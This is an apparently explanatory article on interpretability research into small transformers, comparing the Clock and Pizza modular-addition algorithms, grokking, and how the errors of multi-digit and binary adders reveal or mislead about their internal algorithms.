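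The argument is heuristic because it replaces cos *x* with 1 − *x*²/2, which is accurate only for small *x*, and because the frequencies in real networks are neither random nor equally weighted. With only three circles, the frequencies 17, 3 and 44 give a margin of 1.06 out of 3, or 35%, which is better than the theorem requires. But the main prediction, that the number of frequencies should grow with the logarithm of the modulus, matched the networks that McCracken and colleagues trained on moduli from single digits to several thousand. They also found that networks with more frequencies had larger margins. A network can solve the task with one frequency, but training rarely produces such a network.

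More frequencies also make the errors less informative. If a Clock network with *p* = 59 used all 29 frequencies equally, the correct answer would score 29 and every wrong answer would score exactly −0.5. Every wrong answer would then be equally likely, so the errors would not indicate any particular frequency.

Some networks do learn every frequency, but their errors should still follow a pattern. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied networks with a single hidden layer and no attention, the transformer component that moves information between positions in the text. In their analysis, each circle's score is multiplied by cos²(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*), which is the Pizza multiplier squared. This product equals

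½ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*) + ¼ cos(2π*k*(2*a* − *c*)/*p*) + ¼ cos(2π*k*(2*b* − *c*)/*p*).

Summed over all the frequencies, the first term gives a peak at the correct answer, *a* + *b*, and the other two give peaks half as high at 2*a* and 2*b*. For 5 + 7, the smaller peaks are at 10 and 14. These peaks come from the way the network multiplies angles, but an observer who saw the resulting errors might reasonably conclude that the network sometimes reads one of its inputs twice.

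### How the errors change during training

Nanda and colleagues trained their main network on 30% of the possible sums and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training sum right but still failed most of the others. It started to get nearly all of those right only after around 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed jump known as *grokking*.

A network that has only memorised its training data makes errors that depend on which sums it has seen. He, Wang and colleagues trained a network on three quarters of the sums modulo 23. Its accuracy on unseen sums first fell from 5%, about what guessing would give, to 0%, while it learned the sums that appeared in the training data in both orders and got wrong those that appeared in only one. Once it had memorised all the training sums, it also got their mirror images right, such as 7 + 5 when it had seen 5 + 7, but it failed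 on sums it had seen in neither order. An observer who knew which sums were in the training data could correctly infer that the network was using something like a lookup table that ignored the order of the inputs, but to anyone else the failures would look random.

Later in training, the errors become misleading, because the general algorithm forms long before they disappear. Nanda and colleagues divided training into three phases. The network memorised the training data until about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through that data). It then built the circles until about epoch 9,400, while its performance on unseen sums barely changed. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, it removed the memorised solution, and accuracy on unseen sums jumped. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), noise from the memorised solution had been obscuring the general one.

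Nanda and colleagues could see this because they knew which frequencies the finished network would use. When they kept only those frequencies in the logits, accuracy on unseen sums rose earlier than the full network's did. So for several thousand epochs, someone judging the network by its errors would have concluded that it had only memorised, when it had also built much of the circuit that later solved the task.

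The choice of training data can also produce errors that look like evidence about the algorithm. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) used the same kind of network as *The Clock and the Pizza*, with *p* = 59. A network trained on a random 80% of the sums got every sum right. The researchers then trained five networks on 92% of the sums, leaving out a 16-by-16 block in the middle of the grid. These networks failed on many sums inside the block, even though they had seen more sums in total. The researchers took this as evidence that the networks rely on having seen similar cases.

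Their conclusion is based on the networks' errors, which could have another explanation. A network could place its numbers on circles and still fail in the block if training never corrected its logits there. Looking for the circles in these networks would help decide between the two explanations, as would checking whether the wrong answers were off by the amounts the Clock or Pizza formula predicts.

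Training well past grokking can change the algorithm's details without changing its accuracy. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 53. Circles appeared at about the time the networks grokked. With continued weight decay, a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, the number of frequencies kept growing towards the maximum of 26, because spreading the margin over many circles needs smaller weights than concentrating it on a few. When Schiffman turned weight decay off after grokking, the number of frequencies stayed small. So the wrong answers a network is likely to give can depend on how long it trained, even if it gets every sum right throughout.

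Errors can also return after grokking. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) followed a one-layer transformer that got every training sum right in every phase compared. Its average accuracy on unseen sums was 40% before grokking, 97% during it and 68% in a later phase of very long training. A network with 68% accuracy could be still learning the general solution or losing it after finding it. The weights distinguished the two cases, because every weight matrix had between three and seven abnormally large components in the late phase and none in the earlier phases.

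## Telling two modular-addition algorithms apart by their outputs

Only the Pizza formula is weak on inputs that lie nearly opposite each other on a circle. An observer choosing between the two formulas could therefore check whether a network's failures depend on the difference *a* − *b*. *The Clock and the Pizza* reports a similar test, but its networks made no mistakes, so the researchers had to look for this dependence in the logits or damage the networks until errors appeared.

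### Two networks that are always right

The researchers trained two small transformers on addition modulo 59 and compared how they work. Model B has ordinary attention, with learned weights that can change with the inputs, so it can multiply the two inputs' representations, as the Clock requires. Model A's attention is fixed to weight both inputs equally, so it can only add their representations, which suits the Pizza. Both models place the numbers on circles and get every sum right, so we cannot tell them apart by their answers alone.

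Logits can distinguish the two algorithms. For each sum, "The Clock and the Pizza" plotted the correct answer's logit in a grid, with *a* − *b* down the side and *a* + *b* along the top. Each row of Model A's grid was nearly uniform, so sums with the same difference had about the same correct logit. Model B's grid had no such rows. The Pizza formula predicts Model A's pattern, because its correct logit depends only on *a* − *b*.

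### Keeping one circle at a time

To produce errors, the researchers used *circle isolation*. A network represents each input number as a list of values, called its embedding. The directions in which the embeddings vary most come in pairs, and the embeddings form one circle along each pair. The researchers kept only one pair of directions and ran the network with its other weights unchanged.

With only its main circle, Model A got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of *a* − *b*. Model B's accuracy after circle isolation did not depend on *a* − *b*. With three circles, Model A reached 91.4% and Model B 100%.

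The Pizza formula correctly predicts where Model A fails but not how often. Even with one circle, the formula gives the right answer for every sum, but the correct answer scores 1 and beats its neighbours by at most 0.0057, so small imperfections in the weights are enough to cause errors. Predicting the 32.8% would require knowing the size of those imperfections. With three circles, Model A fails on about 300 of the 3,481 sums. This is close to the 354 sums for which the formula predicts that one circle contributes almost nothing, although similar totals do not prove that the same sums fail.

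The researchers also compared the logits from each isolated circle with the two formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in Model A's logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. The Clock formula fits this well because the two formulas' predictions are correlated. If a network followed the Pizza formula exactly, the Clock formula would still explain 8/π², or about 81%, of the variance in its logits. Someone who tested only the Clock formula could easily accept the 75% fit and miss the much better formula.

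The main network of Nanda and colleagues was not an exact Pizza, because Clock terms explained 95% of the variance in its logits, well above the 81% expected for an exact Pizza. The remaining 5% could still reflect some dependence on *a* − *b*, up to about half as strong as the Pizza's.

### Extra circles that hide the blind spots

The intact Model A gets the nearly opposite pairs right partly because it has a second set of circles, which the researchers call "accompanying pizzas". Each one has twice the frequency of a main circle, so numbers nearly opposite on the main circle are neighbours on the accompanying one. For example, numbers that differ by 26 are a weak pair on the circle of frequency 17 but are adjacent on the circle of frequency 34, because 34 × 26 = 884, one less than 15 × 59.

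The accompanying circle adds this to the logit of each answer *c*:

−cos(2π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*) · cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*),

where *k* is the frequency of the main circle. When the inputs are nearly opposite, the first cosine is close to −1, so the term favours the correct answer just where the main circle contributes almost nothing.

By the end of training, Model A depended little on the accompanying circles. Deleting only those circles lowered its accuracy from 100% to 99.7%, which is about ten more wrong sums. (The 91.4% is lower because that test discarded everything except the three main circles.) The accompanying circles mattered more earlier in training. In a network of the same type after 600 epochs, removing the accompanying circle lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%.

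The Pizza formula describes only one part of the network, and another part can correct the mistakes the first makes on nearly opposite inputs. An observer who finds no errors on those inputs could therefore wrongly rule out the Pizza algorithm.

### Two scores for sorting networks

The researchers wanted to classify many networks automatically, so they turned their observations into two scores. The first, *distance irrelevance*, measures how little the correct logit depends on *a* − *b*:

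distance irrelevance = (average, over all differences *d*, of the standard deviation of the correct logit among sums with *a* − *b* = *d*) ÷ (standard deviation of the correct logit over all sums).

The score is 0 if the correct logit depends only on *a* − *b*, because the logit then doesn't vary within a group of sums that share a difference. It is close to 1 if *a* − *b* has no effect on the logit. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. If the spread is about the same in every group, a score of *q* means that *a* − *b* accounts for 1 − *q*² of the logit's variance. That is about 97% for Model A and 28% for Model B, so the correct logit depends somewhat on *a* − *b* even in Model B, which was chosen as a typical Clock.

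The second score, *gradient symmetricity*, requires access to the network's internals. For a chosen answer, the researchers calculated how its logit would respond to small changes in the embedding of *a*, and did the same for *b*. Each calculation gives a list of numbers, called a gradient. The score is the cosine similarity between the two gradients, averaged over 100 random combinations of two inputs and an answer. Cosine similarity is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

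A Pizza network first adds the two embeddings, so changing either has the same effect and the score is 1. The Clock formula multiplies the embeddings, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. For a single circle, the gradient for *a* points at the angle of *c* − *b*, and the gradient for *b* points at the angle of *c* − *a*. Their cosine similarity is therefore cos(2π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*), which averages 0 over all pairs. Model A scored 99.37%, very close to the Pizza's value of 1. Model B scored 33.36%, well below the Pizza's value but clearly above the ideal Clock's value of 0.

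| | Model A (Pizza) | Model B (Clock) | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, intact | 100% | 100% | Answers |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% | Embeddings |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 | Logits |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% | Embeddings and gradients |

*The Clock and the Pizza* reports that distance irrelevance typically ranges from 0 to 0.4 for Pizza networks and from 0.4 to 1 for Clock networks. However, its charts separate the two with cutoffs of 0.6 for distance irrelevance and 98% for gradient symmetricity. A network with a distance irrelevance of 0.5 is therefore in the typical Clock range but on the Pizza side of the cutoff. When the two scores conflict, the researchers treat low distance irrelevance as decisive evidence for a Pizza and use high gradient symmetricity to rule out a Clock.

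Distance irrelevance has two weaknesses that follow from its definition. First, it measures what share of the variation in the correct logit depends on *a* − *b* (0 means all of it), however small that variation is. A network whose correct logit is 100 on every sum, apart from a ripple of 0.01 that depends only on *a* − *b*, would score 0 like an ideal Pizza, but it would have no weak inputs. Second, an ideal Clock's correct logit doesn't vary at all, so its score is 0 divided by 0, and a real Clock network's score depends entirely on its deviations from the ideal.

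The other weakness is that the score can change when the network's behaviour does not. Adding the same amount to all 59 logits for a sum changes neither the answer nor any answer's probability, but it would change the distance irrelevance if the amount depended on *a* − *b*. Someone who sees only answers or probabilities therefore can't calculate the score. The margin would be safer because it doesn't change when all the logits shift together.

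### Networks that may be neither

The researchers also trained networks that mixed fixed and ordinary attention in different proportions. Networks tended to become Pizzas when most of the attention was fixed and Clocks when most of it was ordinary. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to become Clocks. The change from Pizza to Clock was continuous, which suggests that some networks are hybrids with both Clock circles and Pizza circles. Errors in a hybrid would depend on *a* − *b* for some circles but not for others, so neither label would predict them well.

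The type of attention does not determine which algorithm a network learns either. After several attempts, the researchers obtained a wide network with fully ordinary attention that scored 0.156 on distance irrelevance and 99.5% on gradient symmetricity, so it counts as Pizza by both tests. They also saw a Pizza-like pattern early in training a network with ordinary attention, but it gradually faded.

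A larger problem is that many networks belong to neither category. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of the networks with two to four layers, had embeddings that formed clean circles. The others had embeddings shaped like lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left most of their algorithms unexplained. The main charts include only the circular networks, so the sharp division between Clock and Pizza applies to a minority of the networks trained. An observer who considered only Clock and Pizza would have assigned the rest to one of them, though both may be wrong.

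*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) used distance irrelevance to test whether networks trained on addition modulo 31 with many different methods all learned the same algorithm. Every network scored above 0.97, so the paper ruled out the Pizza algorithm. It also checked the logits directly. Adding Pizza terms to a fit that already contained the Clock terms raised the explained variance by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for artificial Pizza logits.

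This is good evidence against the Pizza but weaker evidence for the Clock. The networks received the two inputs side by side instead of added together, and *The Clock and the Pizza* found that simple networks of this type usually score very high on distance irrelevance even when their embeddings are not circular. In the standard network that Sager and colleagues trained, the Clock terms explained only 57% of the variance in the logits, although those terms alone classified every unseen sum correctly.

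### Whether there are two algorithms

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one method, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The original theorem lets you recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and only one number is in both sets.

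A prime modulus such as 59 has no useful exact cosets because it has no factors other than 1 and itself. McCracken and colleagues instead use *approximate cosets*, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on a circle. In the network with frequencies 17, 3 and 44, the correct answer to 5 + 7 and its two nearest neighbours on each frequency's circle are {5, 12, 19}, {51, 12, 32} and {8, 12, 16} respectively, and only 12 is in all three sets.

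They tested this by fitting simple waves to the activity of neurons in networks with one to four layers. In many training conditions, they could replace the neurons with the fitted waves without reducing accuracy. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets. This suggests that the networks use the exact method when the modulus allows it.

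McCracken and colleagues accept that Clock and Pizza circuits may compute these sets in very different ways. They compare the two circuits to programs that search a graph in the same order but store their data differently. So the Clock and the Pizza could make different mistakes even if McCracken and colleagues are right that both use a single algorithm. The approximate theorem explains why wrong answers tend to be neighbours of the right one on the circles, but it doesn't predict which inputs the network will get wrong.

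Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) went further in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, arguing that the Clock does not occur naturally. They trained 703 networks of each of four types on addition modulo 59. One type had fixed attention, like Model A, and another had ordinary attention, like Model B. The other two had no attention. One of these added the input embeddings, and the other placed them side by side.

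Their argument begins with the neurons in the first layer after attention. Each neuron's input is approximately a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*. When the two waves have the same starting point φ, their sum equals

2 cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*) · cos(π*k*(*a* + *b*)/*p* + φ).

The first factor is close to zero when the inputs are nearly opposite, so the neuron responds weakly to those pairs, as in the Pizza algorithm. If ordinary attention had already added the angles, as the Clock algorithm requires, the neuron's input would depend only on *a* + *b*.

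To find out whether the waves' starting points matched, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recorded which pair of inputs made each neuron respond most strongly. In networks with either kind of attention, *a* was usually close to *b* in this pair, so the waves were nearly aligned. They also examined a Clock and a Pizza network that *The Clock and the Pizza* had published. In both, the activity of the neurons tuned to one frequency formed a filled disc, as expected for a Pizza, rather than the circle expected for a Clock. The total activity of these neurons was highest when *a* equalled *b* and fell as the inputs moved apart. Since the later weights are the same for every input, they concluded that the logits of Clock networks also depend on *a* − *b*.

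They then calculated both scores for all their networks. For gradient symmetricity, they used all 205,379 combinations of inputs and answer instead of a sample of 100. The networks with fixed attention and those with ordinary attention overlapped on both scores, so neither score could always distinguish the two types.

### What remains of the distinction

The overlap is weaker evidence against there being two algorithms than it first appears. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues grouped the networks by type of attention, and some networks with ordinary attention are Pizzas by the original tests, so the groups would overlap even if the scores identified every algorithm perfectly.

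Their own tables also show large differences. They compared the groups using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two groups of results have the same distribution and grows as the distributions diverge. Between fixed and ordinary attention, it was about 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.77 for gradient symmetricity. The differences on both metrics were far too large to be due to chance. They labelled the difference in gradient symmetricity "very strong" in one table and "extremely strong" in another. Even so, they describe the two groups in the text as very close under all metrics.

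They also found that some neurons respond to *a* + *b* in the way the Clock requires, but only in networks with ordinary attention. They interpret this as a sign that attention weakly multiplies the inputs. Model B's gradient symmetricity of 33% suggests something similar, since it lies between the values for an ideal Clock and an ideal Pizza.

The best reason to keep the distinction between the two algorithms is that, with a circle isolated, Model A failed at particular differences between the inputs and Model B did not. If both networks had the same weaknesses, isolating a circle should have exposed them in both. Similar activity in the first layer doesn't rule out a difference later in the network, because later weights can make up for a weak signal. However, the disc is strong evidence that the published Clock network does not add angles in its attention layer as cleanly as originally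 described. The evidence fits a range of networks better than two separate kinds, with Model A near one end and Model B some distance from the other.

### How the level of description affects the verdict

All of these researchers had the networks' weights and could run every possible input, yet they disagree about whether there are two algorithms or one, partly because they disagree about how much detail belongs in the description of an algorithm. Models A and B do the same thing when described in terms of approximate cosets, but their logit formulas differ. In even finer detail, almost every network is different. When Sager and colleagues changed how training divided its adjustments among neurons, the computation spread from about 154 of 256 neurons to about 254. They still count this as one algorithm, implemented by circuits of different sizes.

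A diagnosis from errors can therefore be right about a network's general method but wrong about its specific algorithm. Suppose an observer collects Model A's wrong answers after damage, finds that they are neighbours of the right answer on three circles, and concludes that the network combines several circles. Everyone in the dispute would accept that. If the observer adds that Model A is a Pizza and Model B is a Clock, *The Clock and the Pizza* supports that claim, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues reject it.

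A testable diagnosis should describe the algorithm in enough detail to predict the network's errors. Knowing that the network places numbers on circles lets us predict which wrong answers are likely. Knowing that the signal weakens when the inputs are nearly opposite each other on a circle also lets us predict which sums the network will get wrong, and anyone can check this without deciding whether the Pizza is a separate algorithm. That question matters more to people who hope to apply an explanation of one network to others, because they need to know which details carry over.

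A similar dispute arose over networks that combine permutations, or reorderings, of five items. *A Toy Model of Universality* proposed that these networks represent each reordering as a matrix, multiply the two matrices, and choose the answer that best matches the product. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same type of network on the same task and concluded that it uses cosets, such as all the reorderings that put item 5 first. In their account, the network scores each possible answer by counting the cosets it shares with the correct one. They proved that this count correlates with the score from the matrix method, so the pattern in the logits that had supported the matrix account fits both. They relied instead on evidence from inside the network. Almost every neuron's input was nearly constant within cosets, and changing the neurons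 to respond to negative inputs as well as positive ones lowered the network's loss, as their account predicts. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both groups had described individual neurons correctly but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. They proposed a third account and tested it by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network faster than by trying every input. Their account guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks, while the coset account never guaranteed more than 0%. But their account also failed on about half of the networks. When they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not be using the coset method, the results pointed the same way, so those interventions had been only weak evidence for the coset account.

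## Predicting failures in networks that add and count

The modular-addition networks made mistakes only after being damaged. Researchers have also worked out the algorithms of two kinds of network that make mistakes without being damaged. One adds multi-digit numbers, and the other adds 1 to a binary number. For both, we can check whether the known algorithm predicts the mistakes, and how much of the algorithm someone could have inferred from the mistakes alone.

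### A one-layer adder

In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a single-layer transformer to add two five-digit numbers. The network writes its answer from left to right, so it must account for carries from columns whose digits it has not yet written. In 555 + 446, for example, the answer 1001 begins with a 1 only because the units produce a carry, which passes through two columns that each add up to 9.

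Quirke and Barez divided addition into sub-tasks that each deal with one column. *Base Add* adds the two digits and drops any ten, so 7 and 6 give 3. *Make Carry 1* checks whether the digits add up to at least 10. *Make Sum 9* checks whether they add up to exactly 9, because such a column passes on any carry it receives.

To produce the thousands digit, the network's three attention heads each read a different column. One does Base Add on the thousands column, another computes whether the hundreds column makes a carry, adds up to 9 or does neither, and the third computes whether the tens column makes a carry. The rest of the layer then turns each of the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations into a digit.

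When Quirke and Barez replaced the Base Add head's output with its average, the network's loss on sums without carries rose from 0.05 to 3.7. (Loss is higher when the network gives the correct answer a lower probability.) Replacing the output of either of the other heads raised the loss only to 0.08, as we would expect of heads that deal with carries. They did not test the claim about the 60 combinations or work out how the network produces the first two digits of the answer, for which it uses more computation than this method needs.

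In Quirke and Barez's summary of the algorithm, each digit of the answer is the Base Add of its column, plus 1 if the next column to the right makes a carry, or if that column adds up to 9 and the one after it makes a carry. Under this two-column rule, columns further to the right have no effect, so the network should fail when a carry has to pass through two or more columns in a row that add up to 9. They report that they predicted this weakness by analysis and then confirmed it by experiment. The loss was low on 45 + 55 = 100 but high on 445 + 555 = 1000. Another network, which they trained from a different random start and with a different answer format, had the same sub-tasks and the same weakness.

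### Three explanations of one wrong answer

The algorithm therefore predicts which sums will fail, but the wrong answers are harder to explain. Quirke and colleagues, who later built larger adders, give 0901 as the wrong answer to 555 + 446. Their explanation, which we can call the one-column rule, is that the network uses only the carries that a column makes by itself. The units give 1 and make a carry. The tens add up to 9, and the carry turns this into 0. The hundreds also add up to 9, and they stay at 9 because the tens don't make a carry by themselves. The thousands digit is 0 for the same reason.

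The two-column rule gives a different wrong answer, 0001. It finds the carry into the hundreds because the tens add up to 9 and the units make a carry, so it writes 0 in the hundreds place. But it misses the carry into the thousands because the hundreds and the tens both add up to 9.

A teacher would probably think first of a pupil who adds from right to left and forgets one carry. This pupil writes 1 for the units and carries 1, writes 0 for the tens but forgets to carry, and then writes 9 for the hundreds, which again gives 901. To test this explanation, the teacher could set sums such as 27 + 38, where the units produce a carry and no column adds up to 9. The forgetful pupil would sometimes get these wrong, but the one-column rule always gives the right answer.

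Mistakes in larger systems do sometimes look like forgetfulness. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) treats certain risky carries in language models as coin flips with a fixed chance of error. The number of carries a model gets right before its first mistake often matches this prediction, though not for every model.

Error rates also help choose between the rules. When two random digits are added, the total is at least 10 in 45% of cases, exactly 9 in 10% and lower in the other 45%. The two-column rule fails when the two columns immediately to the left of a column that makes a carry each total 9. In a five-digit sum this can happen in three places, but only one at a time, so the rule fails on 3 × 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.35% of sums. The same kind of calculation gives the other rates in the table.

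| Columns used to find a carry | Answer to 45 + 55 | Answer to 555 + 446 | Random five-digit sums it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 090 | 0991 | 95% |
| One | 000 | 0901 | 17.4% |
| Two | 100 | 0001 | 1.35% |
| Three | 100 | 1001 | 0.09% |

Quirke and colleagues report about 99% accuracy for the original network. When they trained a one-layer network again, it got 12,621 sums in a million wrong, or 1.26%, which is close to the two-column rule's rate and about a fourteenth of the one-column rule's. The network's low loss on 45 + 55 is also evidence against the one-column rule, which would answer 000. Someone who had only the answer 0901 would therefore choose the one-column rule, but the error rate or a single correct answer to a well-chosen sum would lead them to the two-column rule.

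The simplest way to reconcile the evidence is that 0901 illustrates what a missing carry does and is not typical of the network. In a 2025 version of their paper, Quirke and colleagues say that a model that used only direct carries would produce a similar wrong answer. They also write that the one-layer network could pass a carry across two digits but not three. If the network regularly answered sums like 555 + 446 with 0901, it would miss many carries that the two-column rule finds, and its error rate would be well above 1.35%.

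The two-column rule does not fit perfectly either. The 95% confidence interval for the retrained network's error rate is 1.24% to 1.28%, so if the test sums were random, the network did slightly better than the rule. This may be because it handles the leading digits of the answer differently. In a third of the sums the rule gets wrong, only the leading digit is wrong, and if the network got a fifth of those right, its error rate would be 1.26%. A list of the sums the network got wrong would show whether this is the reason.

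An observer who had such a list, and who thought of comparing rules that use different numbers of columns, could have found the two-column rule without looking inside the network. But other procedures make the same mistakes. Suppose a network adds the two-digit numbers formed by the next two columns to the right and checks whether the total reaches 100. For the hundreds digit of 45 + 55, it finds that 45 + 55 = 100 and adds a carry. For the thousands digit of 555 + 446, it finds that 55 + 44 = 99 and does not add one. This procedure never checks whether a column adds up to 9, but it gives the same answer as the two-column rule on every sum. Quirke and Barez had to examine the attention heads to show that the network deals with each column separately.

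How the observer groups the errors also matters. Quirke and Barez averaged the loss at the end of training for each of three types of sum. Sums in which a column of 9 passed on a carry had the lowest loss, below 0.001, compared with 0.021 for sums with no carries. Quirke and Barez consider these averages uninformative because some types were much more common than others in the training data. An observer who relied on the averages would have concluded that the 9s were the easiest part of the task.

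### What a wrong digit reveals about a carry

All these explanations assume that the network adds each column correctly and makes mistakes only in the carry. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) uses the same assumption to infer which carry a language model used when it made a mistake. A digit that is one too low or one too high implies a carry that was off by one in the same direction. The model's internal activity supports this inference for many of its errors, which lie near the boundary between two neighbouring digits. Other errors are scattered further from the boundary, and for those the wrong digit does not reveal the carry.

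Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed that language models use a version of the one-column rule. In their version, the model checks the next column to the right and, if it adds up to 9, picks at random between a carry and no carry. They calculated that this would get the first digit of a three-digit sum right 97.4% of the time. Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B scored between 94.6% and 98.0%, which they considered a close match.

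However, the 97.4% figure assumes that every column total from 0 to 18 is equally likely. The most common total is 9, because 10 of the 100 possible digit pairs add up to it, so the rule should be right about 95% of the time. Only one of the four scores, Mistral's 94.6% without a worked example in the prompt, is close to that. The other three are between 97.1% and 98.0%, higher than the rule should achieve.

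Their targeted test is better evidence. They wrote five sets of 100 sums, each with a different pattern of carries, and the models had trouble with the first digit only in the two sets where the tens added up to 9. The models' internal activity also contained little information about the units. A simple classifier trained on Gemma's and Mistral's activity as they produced the first digit identified the last digit of the answer less than 24% of the time. Both results support the claim that the models rarely use the units to choose the first digit, but the scores suggest that they do better than picking at random.

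The direction of the errors can also distinguish between rules. The one-column rule can miss carries but never adds extra ones, so its wrong digits are always one too low, or 9 in place of 0. *The Confidence Shortcut* (Kim and No, 2026) found errors in both directions in small networks that add 32-digit numbers. These networks can fill in the digits of an answer in any order and normally start with the digit they give the highest probability. When any carry had to pass through a long run of 9s, every mistake that Kim and No analysed was in the column just past the run. The network had used the carry that column produces instead of the carry it receives. The sum 5 + 1 produces no carry, so the network wrote 6 instead of 7 when a carry arrived. The sum 9 + 5 does produce a carry, so the network wrote 5 instead of 4 when none arrived.

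In 751 cases, one of the networks filled in this column before any digit of the run. Kim and No's rule correctly predicted all 751 digits, of which 441 were right because the two carries happened to be the same and 310 were wrong because they differed. Few error-based diagnoses fit this well, but this one applies only to the order in which the network normally fills in the digits. When Kim and No made it work from right to left, it got every test sum right, so its earlier mistakes did not mean that it was unable to carry through long runs.

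### Adders that almost never fail

Quirke and colleagues used the mistakes of early networks to guide their choice of training data. Those networks failed when a carry had to pass through several 9s, did worse on subtractions with a negative answer, and answered −000000 instead of +000000 when a number was subtracted from itself. The researchers made such cases more common in 60% of the training data. For six-digit numbers, for example, they raised the share of subtractions with two equal numbers from 0.0001% to 0.6%.

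Training the one-layer network on more of the difficult carries made it learn faster but did not lower its loss. Adding a fourth or fifth attention head did not help, and neither did adding a second layer when each layer had only two heads. The smallest network that did much better had two layers with three heads each. The one-layer network seems to have failed because it was too small rather than because it had seen too few difficult carries, but its mistakes would have looked the same in either case.

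Since 29 of the 46 networks made almost no mistakes, the researchers had to find the algorithm by examining the networks' internals. They rejected two hypotheses about their five-digit adder before finding one that fit. They ran this third hypothesis as an ordinary program on a million sums, and it made no mistakes, but any correct method of addition would pass that test. The evidence that the network uses this method came from ablation, which showed which answer digits depended on each component, and from the outputs of several attention heads, which fell into three groups.

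The three groups correspond to a three-valued carry. A column that adds up to 10 or more always makes a carry, and one that adds up to 8 or less never does. A column that adds up to 9 makes a carry only if it receives one, so the network marks it as uncertain and settles it later using the columns to its right. In 555 + 446, the units make a carry, while the tens and hundreds are uncertain. The network combines the tens with the units to find that the tens make a carry, then combines the hundreds with that result to find that the hundreds do too. It completes these steps before it writes the first digit, so it can correctly begin with 1.

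The one-layer network already sorts the neighbouring column into the same three types, but it lacks the chain that would let it settle one 9 after another. Its failures on runs of 9s suggest that something like a chain is missing. They would not show how a better network handles those runs, because every correct method of addition has to handle them.

The accurate networks all use this algorithm but differ in how they carry it out. Different networks can use different heads for the same sub-task, or split it between two heads. Some networks also compute a simple yes-or-no carry that they don't need, and larger networks have more spare components. Among networks that also subtract, one for six-digit numbers used three heads to deliver the "borrow" to the final calculation, while one for eight-digit numbers used a single head. These differences do not affect the answers, so outputs cannot reveal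 them.

One five-digit adder also seems to keep a trace of how it learned. By the time it writes the hundreds digit, it has already computed the correct carry from the tens and could reuse it. Activation patching showed that it instead recalculates the carry from the tens column alone and uses the earlier result only when the two disagree. Quirke and colleagues think the network learned the simple calculation first and the correction later. If so, its mistakes during training may have resembled those of the one-column rule, but the finished network's answers show no sign of this.

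A finding about a network's internals can also suggest where its few remaining mistakes will be. Networks that both add and subtract start estimating the sign of a subtraction as soon as they read its first digit, because a number that starts with 8 or 9 is likely to be the larger of the two. Quirke and colleagues point out that this early estimate is sometimes wrong and makes it harder to reach a very low error rate. If the rest of the network does not always correct it, wrong signs should be unusually common on subtractions such as 81,000 − 95,000. Anyone could check this from the network's answers alone.

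### Adding 1 to a binary number

Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023), in *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*, trained small transformers to add 1 to a binary number. For example, 10011 (19) becomes 10100 (20). The correct method is to change the 1s at the right-hand end to 0s and the nearest 0 before them to 1. A program can do this by repeating one step, moving left until it finds a 0. The researchers wanted to know whether networks would learn this repeated step from examples alone. (In their other task, listing the contents of a tree, the networks learned to track brackets.)

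To find out what a network had learned, researchers interfered with its answer as it wrote. When they changed digits it had already written, it usually still wrote the rest correctly. But changing the signals that mark each digit's position had a strong effect. When they moved the signal marking the place just before the final run of digits, the network immediately began to write a 1 followed by 0s. Changing the signal for the end of the number could make it stop early.

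From this they worked out the algorithm. The network uses the input to determine how long the answer should be and where the part it can copy ends. It copies that part, writes a 1, and then writes 0s until it reaches that length. For 10011, it copies 10, writes 1, and adds two 0s. This shortcut gives the right answer without repeating any step.

The shortcut has nothing to copy when every digit is a 1. The answer to 111 + 1 is 1000, so the network should write the leading 1 and go straight to the 0s. The place where it normally stops copying would be before the start of the number. Zhang and colleagues report that the network failed on every input of this kind, and that 91% of all its failures were one digit short, such as answering 100 (4) instead of 1000 (8).

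They describe this as correctly predicting 91% of the failures, but the algorithm predicts only which inputs will fail, not what the network will write instead. The shortcut does not apply to inputs made up entirely of 1s, so failures there are expected. The researchers explained the wrong answers only after observing them. The network divides its prediction between two symbols for the first digit, because a leading 1 has its own symbol, and then stops too early.

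The errors alone would have helped somewhat. Only 17 of the numbers up to 131,072, the largest used in training, are made up entirely of 1s in binary. A random test would probably miss them, but someone testing an adder might well try them deliberately, because adding 1 to them is the binary version of 999 + 1. After finding the mistakes, that person could rule out an adder that works from right to left and drops the last carry, because it would answer with all 0s.

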